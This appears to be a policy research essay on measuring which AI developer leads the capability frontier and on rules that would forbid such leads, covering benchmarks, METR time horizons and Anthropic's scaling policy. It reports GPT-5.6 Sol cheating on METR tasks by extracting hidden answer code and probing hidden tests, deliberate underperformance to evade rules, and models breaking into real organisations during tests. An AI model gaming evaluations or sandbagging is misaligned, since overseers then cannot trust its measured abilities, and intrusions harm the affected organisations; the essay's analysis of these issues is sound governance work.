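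Claude Fable 5 has had three different results against GPT-5.5 Pro. When it came out, Epoch announced a record score of 161, against 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro, which ProPakistani, a news site, described as Anthropic's first lead in over a year. The analysis of leads puts Fable 5 behind by 0.3 points, and the September data put it ahead by 0.8. A rule based on the index would have to name an edition, most naturally the one in force on the day of release. Otherwise a revision could put a company in breach months after it acted, or a company could wait for a revision to clear it.

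Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the change to Bayesian methods moved scores by about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. They rightly call this a small change for frontier models' scores, but it is larger than several of the leads in the table. A week later, Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, criticised how the new version treats perfect scores. The statistical model cannot handle a score of exactly 100 per cent, so Epoch enters it as 99.9. The calculation depends on the logarithm of the distance from 100, so even the small change to 99.99 makes that logarithm a third larger in magnitude.

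The new method offers a better kind of margin because it lets Epoch estimate how likely one model is to be more capable than another. Bogaart and her co-authors give Astra a 99 per cent chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 and a 72 per cent chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. A rule could count a model as an advance only if it had, for example, a 90 per cent chance of exceeding every model in the comparison group. However, a model with little evidence about its capabilities would be less likely to reach that threshold, so a company could avoid having its model counted as an advance by making it hard to test.

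Other indices can lead to different conclusions. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index with its own choice of tests. On 4 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a version with more held-out data, which developers cannot see in advance. The company had also corrected errors in an answer key and stopped counting slow but correct code as a failure on one test. Fable 5.1 led Astra in this version. Three days later, *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* listed both models at 53. Later that month, the company's page *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* listed Anthropic's new model at 58. Anthropic therefore advanced the public frontier by five points on this index when it released Opus 5.5, but probably did not advance it on Epoch's. Astra was already out and, by Epoch's index, was more likely than not the better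 model.

Some disagreement of this kind is unavoidable when one number has to represent many skills. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives an extreme example. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but score near chance on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single index can reproduce both patterns, so the paper uses four scales instead of one. Epoch itself warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field.

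### Selective reporting and deliberate underperformance

Developers normally want high scores. Epoch acknowledges that they might publish only flattering results or optimise a model for particular benchmarks, and it counters selective publication by running its own tests and collecting scores from independent leaderboards. A rule against leading gives a company a reason to want lower scores for its own models. It could leave out its best results, run the tests with little computation or poor tools, or train the model to fail certain questions. Independent testing of the released product works well against missing results and weak set-ups, but it won't necessarily reveal that a model has learned to underperform.

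The company also benefits when rivals' scores are inflated. If a competitor has trained its model to do well on popular benchmarks, its inflated score raises the maximum in R, so other developers can score higher without exceeding it. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than other developers.

Epoch calculates an ECI only for models with at least four benchmark scores between 10 and 90 per cent, because scores near the extremes carry little information. A model that scored above 90 per cent on nearly everything might therefore have no ECI until Epoch found harder tests. A rule that relied on the index would then fail to cover the kind of model it was written for.

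### Whether the frontier can be measured at all

On a podcast in September 2026, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, discussed proposals to pace the frontier by deliberately limiting how fast the most capable models improve. ChinaTalk, which publishes the podcast, summarized him as arguing that "nobody can measure the frontier", though he still preferred pacing to a pause. A month earlier, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had proposed that the US government learn to measure it. The paper suggests using a unified metric such as the ECI, keeping some benchmarks private to make gaming harder, and giving third parties access to companies' internal models. Based on the results, officials would adjust limits on how companies use their computing power.

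Lambert is right about small leads. A 0.3-point difference between two models released on the same day would mean little even with private questions or better access. But the regulators in this proposal would mostly need to know how fast the frontier was moving, and the index is much better at measuring that. An error of two or three points makes it impossible to settle who was first in February 2026, though it matters fairly little when the frontier has risen by more than 25 points in under two years. Private tests would also require the public to trust the testers' account of questions it could not see.

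A company that wants to deny having advanced the frontier can therefore dispute the harness, the index, the edition and the margin, and when its lead is a point or two, it will often have a reasonable case. These arguments are much weaker for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. Bogaart and colleagues report a record ECI of 174 for the model, against 169 for the previous leader, Astra. Five points is about four months of progress at the recent rate. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of that size roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate.

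Anthropic could still argue that general capability is the wrong thing to measure, but a condition meant to limit danger can hardly excuse a model for being more intelligent than it is useful. The newsletter *AI #197* described such a model in December. It called OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model and judged that it had the intelligence but "took steps back on many forms of usefulness", and its author still mostly used Opus 5.5. A better defence for Anthropic would be that a rival already had an equally good unreleased model, though scores for released models can't settle whether one did.

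## Leads in a single category of capability

The general form of the rule gives each model one number, but a benchmark table lists several scores for each model. If one model leads in coding and another in mathematics, nobody can say which is the most capable without deciding how much each skill counts.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's launch post from September 2026, includes a long table of such lists. The extract below covers four models and four tests, with scores in per cent. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks that a model does by typing commands into a computer. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 difficult questions from mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, which the models here answered using tools. DeepSWE tests software engineering.

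| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Humanity's Last Exam | FrontierMath Tier 4 | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9 | 57.2 | 97.6 | 74.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8 | 65.0 | 87.8 | 67.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 44.5 | 63.8 | 87.8 | 69.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.6 | 63.6 | 73.2 | 73.7 |

Astra leads on three of the four tests and on ARC-AGI-3 with either harness, but it trails all three Claude models on Humanity's Last Exam.

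### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

Some comparisons don't require any weighting of skills. Let c₁(m), …, cₖ(m) be model m's scores in k categories. Then m dominates another model r if

**cᵢ(m) ≥ cᵢ(r) for every category i, and cⱼ(m) > cⱼ(r) for at least one category j**

A model m dominates a model r if m is at least as good as r at everything and better at something. The Pareto frontier is the set of models that no other model dominates.

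On the first three tests in the table, Fable 5.1 dominates both Opus 5, which it beats on all three, and Fable 5, which it beats on two and ties on the third. Neither Astra nor Fable 5.1 dominates the other, so those two make up the Pareto frontier. Adding DeepSWE, on which Fable 5.1 has the lowest score, puts all four models on the frontier. Except in the case of exact ties, adding a test never removes a model from the frontier, so with enough tests almost every good model will be on it.

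Opus 5 and Fable 5 don't lead on any test, but they are on this Pareto frontier because each has a combination of scores that no other model matches. A rule that allowed a company to release only dominated models would therefore be stricter than a rule against category leads. It would also be very easy to break, since a respectable score on one more test might be enough.

### No lead in any category

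The simplest category rule applies the general form to each category separately and counts a lead in any one as an advance. With margins of zero, this rule forbids nearly every strong model, partly because some models will lead a category by luck. If five equally good models take ten tests and chance alone decides which comes first on each, the probability that a given model leads on at least one test is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent.

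The rule can also cover models that are not the best overall. Without Astra in OpenAI's table, Gemini 3.8 Flash would lead on DeepSWE by 0.1 points and on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, by 0.7 points. But it scored 19.1 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, far below the Claude models.

Leads in coding are often just as thin. On 1 October, Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) put Claude Opus 5.5 first on an older version of Terminal-Bench, with 87.64 per cent against Astra's 87.27. That version has 89 tasks, so the difference was a third of one task. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* had Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, leading the newer version with 67.2 per cent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1.

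Other companies led on other tests that month. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the new Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, although Fable's score covered only 113 of the 122 tasks. Thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's composite index at its maximum setting and tied with its rivals at a lower one. If any such lead counts as advancing the frontier, three companies did so that month. Requiring a minimum margin would exclude the smallest leads, but the margin would have to be set separately for each test, since a single task is worth 1.5 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and a single question only 0.04 on Humanity's Last Exam.

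It can also be unclear whether a new capability counts as a category. In October 2024 Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate an ordinary desktop computer by looking at screenshots, moving the cursor and typing. Anthropic was the first leading developer to offer this to customers, as an experimental feature. The model had no clear overall lead, because OpenAI's o1-preview, released the month before, was stronger in mathematics. Whether Anthropic advanced the frontier therefore depends on whether computer use already counted as a category. A rule against advancing the frontier in any category on a fixed list from 2023 would probably have left out computer use, so Anthropic would have complied. If the rule had covered every category, including new ones, Anthropic would have broken it by being first, even if the feature worked badly.

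Computer use has since become a standard category, and competition in it is close. In OpenAI's table, Astra scores 72.6 per cent on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0 and Opus 5 scores 70.2. A company that opens a category may therefore lead it only briefly, though it may also have shown rivals that the category is worth entering.

### No lead overall

A rule based only on a composite index would let a company avoid most of these accidental breaches, but an average lets weakness in harmless subjects cancel strength in dangerous ones. On an index of nine equally weighted tests, a model that leads by 24 points on hacking but trails by three points on each of the other eight would only tie overall.

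Astra comes close to being a real example. In OpenAI's table, it scores 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, behind Fable 5.1 (65.7), Opus 5 (63.1) and Fable 5 (62.1). But it scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, against 78.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous best, and 70 for Opus 5. On the related ExploitGym, it scored 42.4 per cent, while no other model in the table exceeded 30.4. OpenAI classified Astra's hacking ability as Critical, the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities.

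On that version of the index, a rule against overall leads would have permitted Astra and forbidden Fable 5.1, which was 4.8 points ahead of any other company's best model, excluding Astra. This seems backwards if the purpose is to limit danger. The same rule applied to the ECI would have forbidden Astra, which led on that index, but catching a large advance in hacking shouldn't depend on a lucky choice of index.

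### Leads in dangerous categories

A third rule would forbid leads only in categories that matter for catastrophic risk. One participant in the forum discussion *Does Claude-3 push capabilities?* similarly argued that "frontier" had two meanings, the best published benchmark results and the greatest added risk of catastrophe. He thought Claude 3 had advanced the first under certain conditions but left the second almost unchanged.

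OpenAI's framework already has a list of categories. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and High in AI self-improvement. Under a rule with these three categories and a five-point margin, Fable 5.1's lead on Humanity's Last Exam and Kimi's on Terminal-Bench would be allowed, but the original Astra would be in breach on both hacking tests. This rule matches most people's sense of which lead was dangerous much better than the other two rules do.

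Deciding what belongs to a category is difficult. Terminal-Bench includes machine-learning and security tasks alongside ordinary software work, so a critic could count Kimi's lead as one in self-improvement or hacking, while Moonshot could call it a lead in general programming. Unless the rule names particular tests, the company will choose the description that suits it.

Safeguards also complicate the measurement. OpenAI measured Astra's hacking scores with its production safeguards off, but the launched version refuses to write working demonstrations of attacks. With the safeguards on, Astra might not lead in any dangerous capability. But safeguards can fail, and the assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra mentions that OpenAI adjusted the model's refusals after finding it had become easier to trick. A rule about capability should therefore use scores measured without safeguards, although outsiders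 can rarely get them. OpenAI left Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three life-science tests because the models refused most of the questions, so the table can't show which model leads in biology.

A list of separate categories also misses dangers that come from combining skills. Suppose one model scores 90 in hacking and 40 in autonomous work, and another scores 40 and 90. A new model that scores 85 in both leads in neither, so the rule permits it. It may still be the most dangerous of the three, because it can carry out a long attack without help. The rule could make such a combination its own category, but somebody would have to think of it beforehand.

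### How METR measures autonomous work

Autonomy matters for several of these risks, above all self-improvement, and its most prominent measure is the time horizon. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The paper found that OpenAI's o3 had a 50 per cent time horizon of about 110 minutes, meaning it had an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled human that long, regardless of how long o3 takes.

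METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and uses the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts as each task's length. For the other tasks, it uses estimates or times from quality checks. It then chooses a harness for the AI model and runs the model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks. Programs and people look for runs in which the model exploited a loophole, and several reviewers decide the score of each suspicious run.

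METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. One can write it as

**p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)**

- p(t) is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human time t.
- H is the 50 per cent time horizon.
- β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

When t equals H, the fraction is one half. If β is 1 and H is 12 hours, the 80 per cent horizon is three hours, because (3/12)¹ is 0.25 and 1/1.25 is 0.8. The curve averages over tasks that vary a lot. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

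METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it used in the first half of 2026. The formula helps explain why. With β at 1, a model that succeeds on 40 per cent of 16-hour tasks has a horizon of about 11 hours, while one that succeeds on 94 per cent has a horizon of about 250 hours. A suite with few tasks that long can't measure the success rate precisely enough to distinguish the two models, so rescoring a handful of runs can change the estimate enormously.

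### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

This happened with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it included exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

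| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

After discarding the attempts, METR had no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval in the second row is so wide. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

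Which model appears to lead depends on whether cheating counts as success. METR had put Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not release generally, at "at least 16 hours". Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that, by the standard method, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. If cheating counts as success, Sol seems to be far ahead. Even the standard comparison is uncertain, because the figure for Mythos is only a lower bound and the interval around Sol's 11.3 hours extends to 40 hours. A rule based on autonomy therefore could not have established which model led.

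METR's standard method makes sense for measuring useful work, since a programmer who steals the answer hasn't shown they can write the program. But it lowers the measured horizon of a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly. METR believes prompts and the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a company that wanted to keep its model's horizon below a rival's might do so by giving the model careless instructions. A rule could require another run with instructions that discourage cheating, and treat the result as undecided if the estimates still differed this much.

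METR instead relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which led it to believe that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. That conclusion is plausible, but it rests partly on OpenAI's own figures. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but it cautions readers against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

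METR doesn't cover every model either. Its list of measurements, last updated in May, has no horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. The highest published horizon may therefore be below the public frontier, and a company could appear to take the lead only because METR had not yet tested a rival's stronger model.

### Whether autonomy is one category

A lead on METR's tasks may not carry over to other work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons.

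Real research is harder still. Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that METR's horizons greatly overstate the length of research tasks that AI can complete. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50 per cent horizon of perhaps two or three hours on OpenAI's own work. This is well below even the lowest estimate for Sol, though the two sets of tasks are hardly comparable.

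Naam's criticism weakens forecasts more than it weakens a rule about who leads. If METR's tasks overstate every model's ability equally, the order of the models stays the same. The order could be wrong if some developers train more heavily than others on tasks that a program can grade, because METR's tests would then overstate their models' ability more.

Success rates also vary widely between tasks within AI research. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. One company could lead in monitoring training runs and another in writing the serving code, and both could deny leading in self-improvement.

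METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. On tasks like that, a rule against leading would have to compare models that all fail. The first model to produce a useful design might matter more than one that added another ten hours to its time horizon.

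## Releasing nothing better than rivals have released

Whatever measure a rule uses, a company can avoid taking the public lead by holding back a strong model until a rival has released one at least as good. A matching rule requires the company to do this, but lets it train whatever it likes. The second-best policy that Gwern remembered was close to a matching rule, and Anthropic's delay of the first Claude in 2022 looks like one application of it.

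In the notation of the general form, a company may release model m on date t only if

**c(m) ≤ max { c(r) : r in R(t) } + δ**

Here R(t) contains only other companies' models. If it also contained the company's own, a company already in the lead could satisfy the rule by matching its own best model. The rule has three main forms.

- The strict form counts only models that rivals have released by date t, and sets the margin, δ, at zero. A tie is allowed.
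- The margin form counts the same models but lets the company exceed the best of them by δ points.
- The anticipatory form adds models that rivals have announced, or that the company expects them to release soon.

### A dated example

Suppose in January a company finishes a model that scores 155, when the best model its rivals have released scores 150. In February a rival announces a model that scores 156, which it releases in April.

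| Form | What the company needs before it can release | Earliest release |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | A released rival scoring at least 155 | April |
| Margin of three points | A released rival scoring at least 152 | April |
| Margin of five points | A released rival scoring at least 150 | January |
| Announced models count | An announced rival scoring at least 155 | February |
| Expected models count | A confident forecast of such a rival | January |

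A margin matters here only if it covers the whole gap. The last form is the loosest because it depends on the company's own forecast. If the rival's model is delayed until September, the company will have led for eight months in good faith, and it can't easily withdraw its model.

Announcements are firmer evidence, but they can come long before a release. According to Epoch AI's model list, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. Epoch scores o3 at 147.1 and o1, the best model on sale that December, at 142.7. If announced models count, another company could have released a model 4.4 points better than any on the market that December and still complied. This assumes the o3 announced in December was as good as the one released in April, which outsiders had little way to check.

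### If every company follows the rule

Under the strict form, nobody in the example could ever release a model above 150. The companies with the 155 and 156 models would each wait for the other to release first. The public frontier would stay at 150 while the private frontier kept rising. One company outside the rule could end this by releasing a better model, and it would then decide how fast the public frontier moved.

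The frontier keeps moving if companies may exceed their rivals' best model by up to five points. One company releases a model that scores 155 in January, and a rival releases one that scores 156 in April. The first company may then release a model that scores as high as 161.

If announced models count and every company announces its best one, the public frontier settles at the level of the second-best company. The company with the 155 model can release it because a rival has announced 156, but the company with the 156 model can't release it because no rival has announced anything as good. But announcing a model only allows rivals to release more, so a company has little reason to do it unless it expects rivals to announce theirs too.

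### How long leads last

The length of the wait depends on how quickly rivals catch up. GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days by Epoch's count, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it. (Epoch dates Opus to 29 February 2024, a few days before Anthropic launched it.) Counting Opus, 17 models had taken the lead by June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads was o1's, at 98 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* takes the figures as a sign of much fiercer competition, with faster but smaller advances.

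However, seven weeks is probably an underestimate of the wait, because Epoch treats a lead as over when any model matches it, even one from the same company, while a matching rule requires a rival's model. For example, o1 ended o1-mini's 96-day lead, but OpenAI made both models, so o1 would not have allowed OpenAI to release o1-mini under a matching rule. The last column below shows how long a company would have waited under the strict form, based on Epoch's scores and release dates and assuming that its rivals released the same models on the same days.

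| Model | Release | Days in the lead | First rival at least as good | Days until that rival's release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 352 | Claude 3 Opus | 352 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 84 | o1-mini | 84 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 61 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 49 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 |

A small margin can make a large difference to how long a developer has to wait. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026. Its closest rival, Claude Fable 5, came out 47 days later and scored 0.3 points lower in this edition of the index. With a margin of half a point, OpenAI could have released GPT-5.5 Pro on the day Claude Fable 5 came out, but under the strict form it would still have been waiting when Epoch's analysis ended.

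Epoch also counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is well within the margin of error. It thinks several leads would lengthen moderately if it counted only statistically significant changes. The scores are also retrospective, so a company deciding at the time would have had somewhat different numbers.

### What waiting costs and buys

In the example, the strict form costs the company three months' sales of its best model. Those months are the most valuable because they are the only ones in which it would have had the best product on the market. The company can reduce the loss by selling a weakened version that scores 150. The delay doesn't have to grow from one model to the next if the company keeps training at the same speed, though lost income might eventually slow the training.

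In return, nobody outside the company can use a model above 150 for another three months. The delay is temporary, because from April the best public model scores 156 whether or not the company waited, as long as the rival's schedule doesn't depend on the company's. A wait of seven weeks, the length of a typical recent lead, is equivalent to a little under two points of progress at the ECI's recent rate.

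The rule therefore delays releases the longest when a company is far ahead, which is also when the company gives up the most by following it. If OpenAI had applied the strict form to GPT-4, it would have kept its best model off the market for almost a year. The wait might have been longer, because rivals would have been working without GPT-4 to try to match.

While it waits, a company can test the model and improve its safeguards, but other improvements can prolong the wait. If better tools raise the model's score from 155 to 157 by April, the model will score higher than the rival's 156, and the company must either remove the tools before release or keep waiting.

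### Two releases on the same day

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. OpenAI's release came minutes after Anthropic's, according to *OpenAI launches new agentic coding model* (Ropek, 2026). Anthropic's launch post claimed the highest score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, while OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) called Codex "the most capable agentic coding model to date". Price Per Token's newsletter *Anthropic and OpenAI Release New Models on February 5th* gave the Terminal-Bench scores as 65.4 for Opus and 77.3 for Codex. If those scores are comparable, Opus held the highest score for only a few minutes.

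The order of the two releases changes the verdict on both companies. The table below uses the ECI scores from Epoch's analysis of leads to compare each model with the best one another company had already released.

| Order | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3 Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic first, as happened | 0.8 points above GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.3 points above Opus 4.6 |
| OpenAI first | 0.3 points below GPT-5.3 Codex | 2.4 points above Gemini 3 Pro |

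Under the strict form, both companies broke the rule. Anthropic could have complied by waiting an hour, with almost no harm to itself, but it may not have known what OpenAI was about to do. With a one-point margin, both companies complied, but OpenAI did so only because Anthropic released first. If OpenAI had released Codex a few minutes before Opus, it would have exceeded its rivals by 2.4 points.

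A sensible rule would compare each release with the models available at the end of the previous day. Opus would then be 0.8 points ahead of its best rival and Codex 2.4 points ahead, whichever came out first. Each company could also tell before a release whether it would comply.

### Whether a close second still speeds up the race

A company that never leads can still push the leader to develop models faster. In the example, the company has had its model ready since January and can release it the same day the rival releases its own in April. The rival then leads by only one point from the start, though it might have hoped to be comfortably ahead for several months. To get a comfortable lead, it needs a better model sooner than it had planned. The matching rule may add to this pressure, because a company with a finished model in reserve can respond at once.

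Defenders of near-frontier companies can reply that a follower does not set the pace. If the leader stops at 150, a follower bound by the strict form has to stop at 150 too, at least in what it sells. The leader can therefore slow down without worrying that this follower will overtake it. A company that refuses the rule can't give the leader that valuable assurance.

The assurance is worth less when there are several rivals, since a third company that hasn't accepted the rule can overtake both. It also depends on the leader believing the promise. The reply doesn't really resolve the worry about pressure, because a follower decides how close to stay. A company that took that worry seriously could adopt a negative margin and stay, for example, five points behind the best released model. The rule's value depends heavily on how much leaders speed up when a rival is close, which is an empirical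 question.

### Previews and limited access

Companies often give a model to a few chosen organisations before or instead of selling it, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. A matching rule has to specify whether such a model counts as released. A company may be tempted to count a rival's preview as a release, which raises the maximum in R, while describing its own preview as testing.

Matching access as well as capability would prevent this. Let a(m) be the breadth of access that the company plans for model m, on a scale that runs from selected testers through paying customers to anyone who can download the weights. The company may release m only if

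**c(m) ≤ max { c(r) : r in R(t) and a(r) ≥ a(m) } + δ**

A rival's model now counts only if access to it is at least as broad as access to the model being released. Under this rule, after Mythos Preview, a rival could offer an equally good model to selected organisations but could not sell it to the public.

This version is much stricter about open weights. In Epoch's list for June 2026, the best open-weight model appears to be GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, at 152.7. GPT-5.5 Pro, which is available only as a service, scores 161.3. A company that published the weights of a model scoring 156 would comply with the simple matching rule but exceed the open-weight frontier by 3.3 points.

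How much a preview should count as a release depends on the purpose of the rule. Giving a model to twenty trusted testers adds little to the risk of misuse. But it may be enough to show competitors what is possible, so a rule meant to prevent racing should probably treat even a small preview as a release. Previews are also harder to compare with other models. Epoch lists an early version of Mythos Preview without a score, so the index doesn't show which models would match it.

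### The lead clause in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect in February 2026, argues against pausing alone, warning that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that under the earlier policy Anthropic had committed to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose author takes significant responsibility for the change, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

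PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* describes the new policy as replacing explicit references to pausing with softer language, but this misses a conditional promise in an appendix about competitors. If Anthropic has developed, or will imminently develop, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it requires a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will "delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this", "until and unless we ...".

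Under both the matching rule and Anthropic's clause, a company that is ahead may have to wait, and a rival's progress can end the wait. But the matching rule is meant to prevent the lead itself, while Anthropic's clause is based on the idea that a lead makes a pause feasible. Under the clause, Anthropic may lead by any distance if its safety argument is good enough. The clause also covers development, so when it applies, it can stop training that a matching rule would allow.

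The policy defines "highly capable" but not "significant lead". In Version 3.0, a model is highly capable if it could take over the work of large, first-rate research groups, or speed that work up enormously, in fields where rapid progress might endanger international security. The working test was whether the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) revises that test and keeps the clause, but still does not specify how large a lead is significant or how to measure it.

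One natural definition would be a lead longer than the safety work is expected to take. If the work takes two months and the nearest competitor is five months behind, Anthropic can finish it and still be ahead. If the work takes eight months, the clause as written lets Anthropic resume once the lead has shrunk enough, even if the safety argument is unfinished.

Uncertainty about competitors also favours going ahead, because the clause applies only when there is clear evidence that nobody else is close. Under a matching rule, by contrast, a company that doesn't know what its rivals have must wait until they release it. Leads typically last about seven weeks, so Anthropic could nearly always argue that a competitor would soon catch up. Leads might become longer, though, if a highly capable model greatly accelerated its owner's research, and the clause was written for such models.

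A second commitment applies when every competitor that has highly capable models, or will soon have them, can make strong safety arguments. Anthropic must then at least match their overall level of risk reduction, and delay until it does. If even one such competitor is careless, neither commitment requires a delay. Version 3.4 adds that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves the decision to the company.

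Version 3.0 does put some checks on that decision. When Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and partly justifies going ahead by citing the risks other developers' systems already pose, its risk report must compare its models with those of relevant competitors. If that argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, must approve the report. If the report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must also see a nearly unredacted version and could publicly dispute Anthropic's estimate of its lead.

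## Training stronger models without releasing them

A company that follows a matching rule may keep a stronger model on its own servers for months, and the rule doesn't limit what the company does with it in the meantime. Whether that matters depends on what effects the model can have without being released.

### Effects of a model nobody can buy

The largest effect is probably on the company's own research. Staff who use a strong model to write code, run experiments and check results can build the next model sooner. Anthropic warned in *Core views on AI safety* that using AI in AI research could make the transition to very powerful systems especially swift. It thought this process had already begun by 2023, with code models that made researchers more productive.

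Suppose a company's best model normally improves by 10 points a year, and an internal model doubles that pace. After six months the company has gained 10 points instead of five. The extra five points appear in a later model, which the company may well release. A rule about release then applies to the later model, but only after the internal model has already sped up its development.

Distillation brings some of the stronger model's capability to customers more directly. A company can use it to keep improving its products up to the limit set by a release rule, while the rule doesn't cover the stronger model because the company hasn't released it.

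Thieves could also spread the capability by copying a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. They would then have the model without the cost of developing it, and the company couldn't take it back. The risk depends on the company's security. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems during a delay to its next training run in late 2026. That number doesn't show how many of the issues could have exposed a model.

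A model can also do harm while it is used only inside the company. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed that its models, including an internal one, broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

Finally, rivals may learn that the model exists, which makes it easier for them to justify spending money on the same goal. Anthropic seems to have had this in mind in 2023, when it said it aimed to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities (even without publication)". Keeping the model completely secret avoids this effect, but it also prevents outsiders from objecting to the model.

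### Four models that companies held back

Anthropic trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research until early 2023, when it said the gap between Claude and the public state of the art was smaller. This probably means that Claude was ahead of anything the public could use in 2022. If so, Anthropic advanced the public frontier that year under a rule that counts training, but not under one that counts only release. "Smaller" also suggests that some gap remained in 2023, so releasing Claude may have broken a strict rule, though not one that allowed a reasonable margin.

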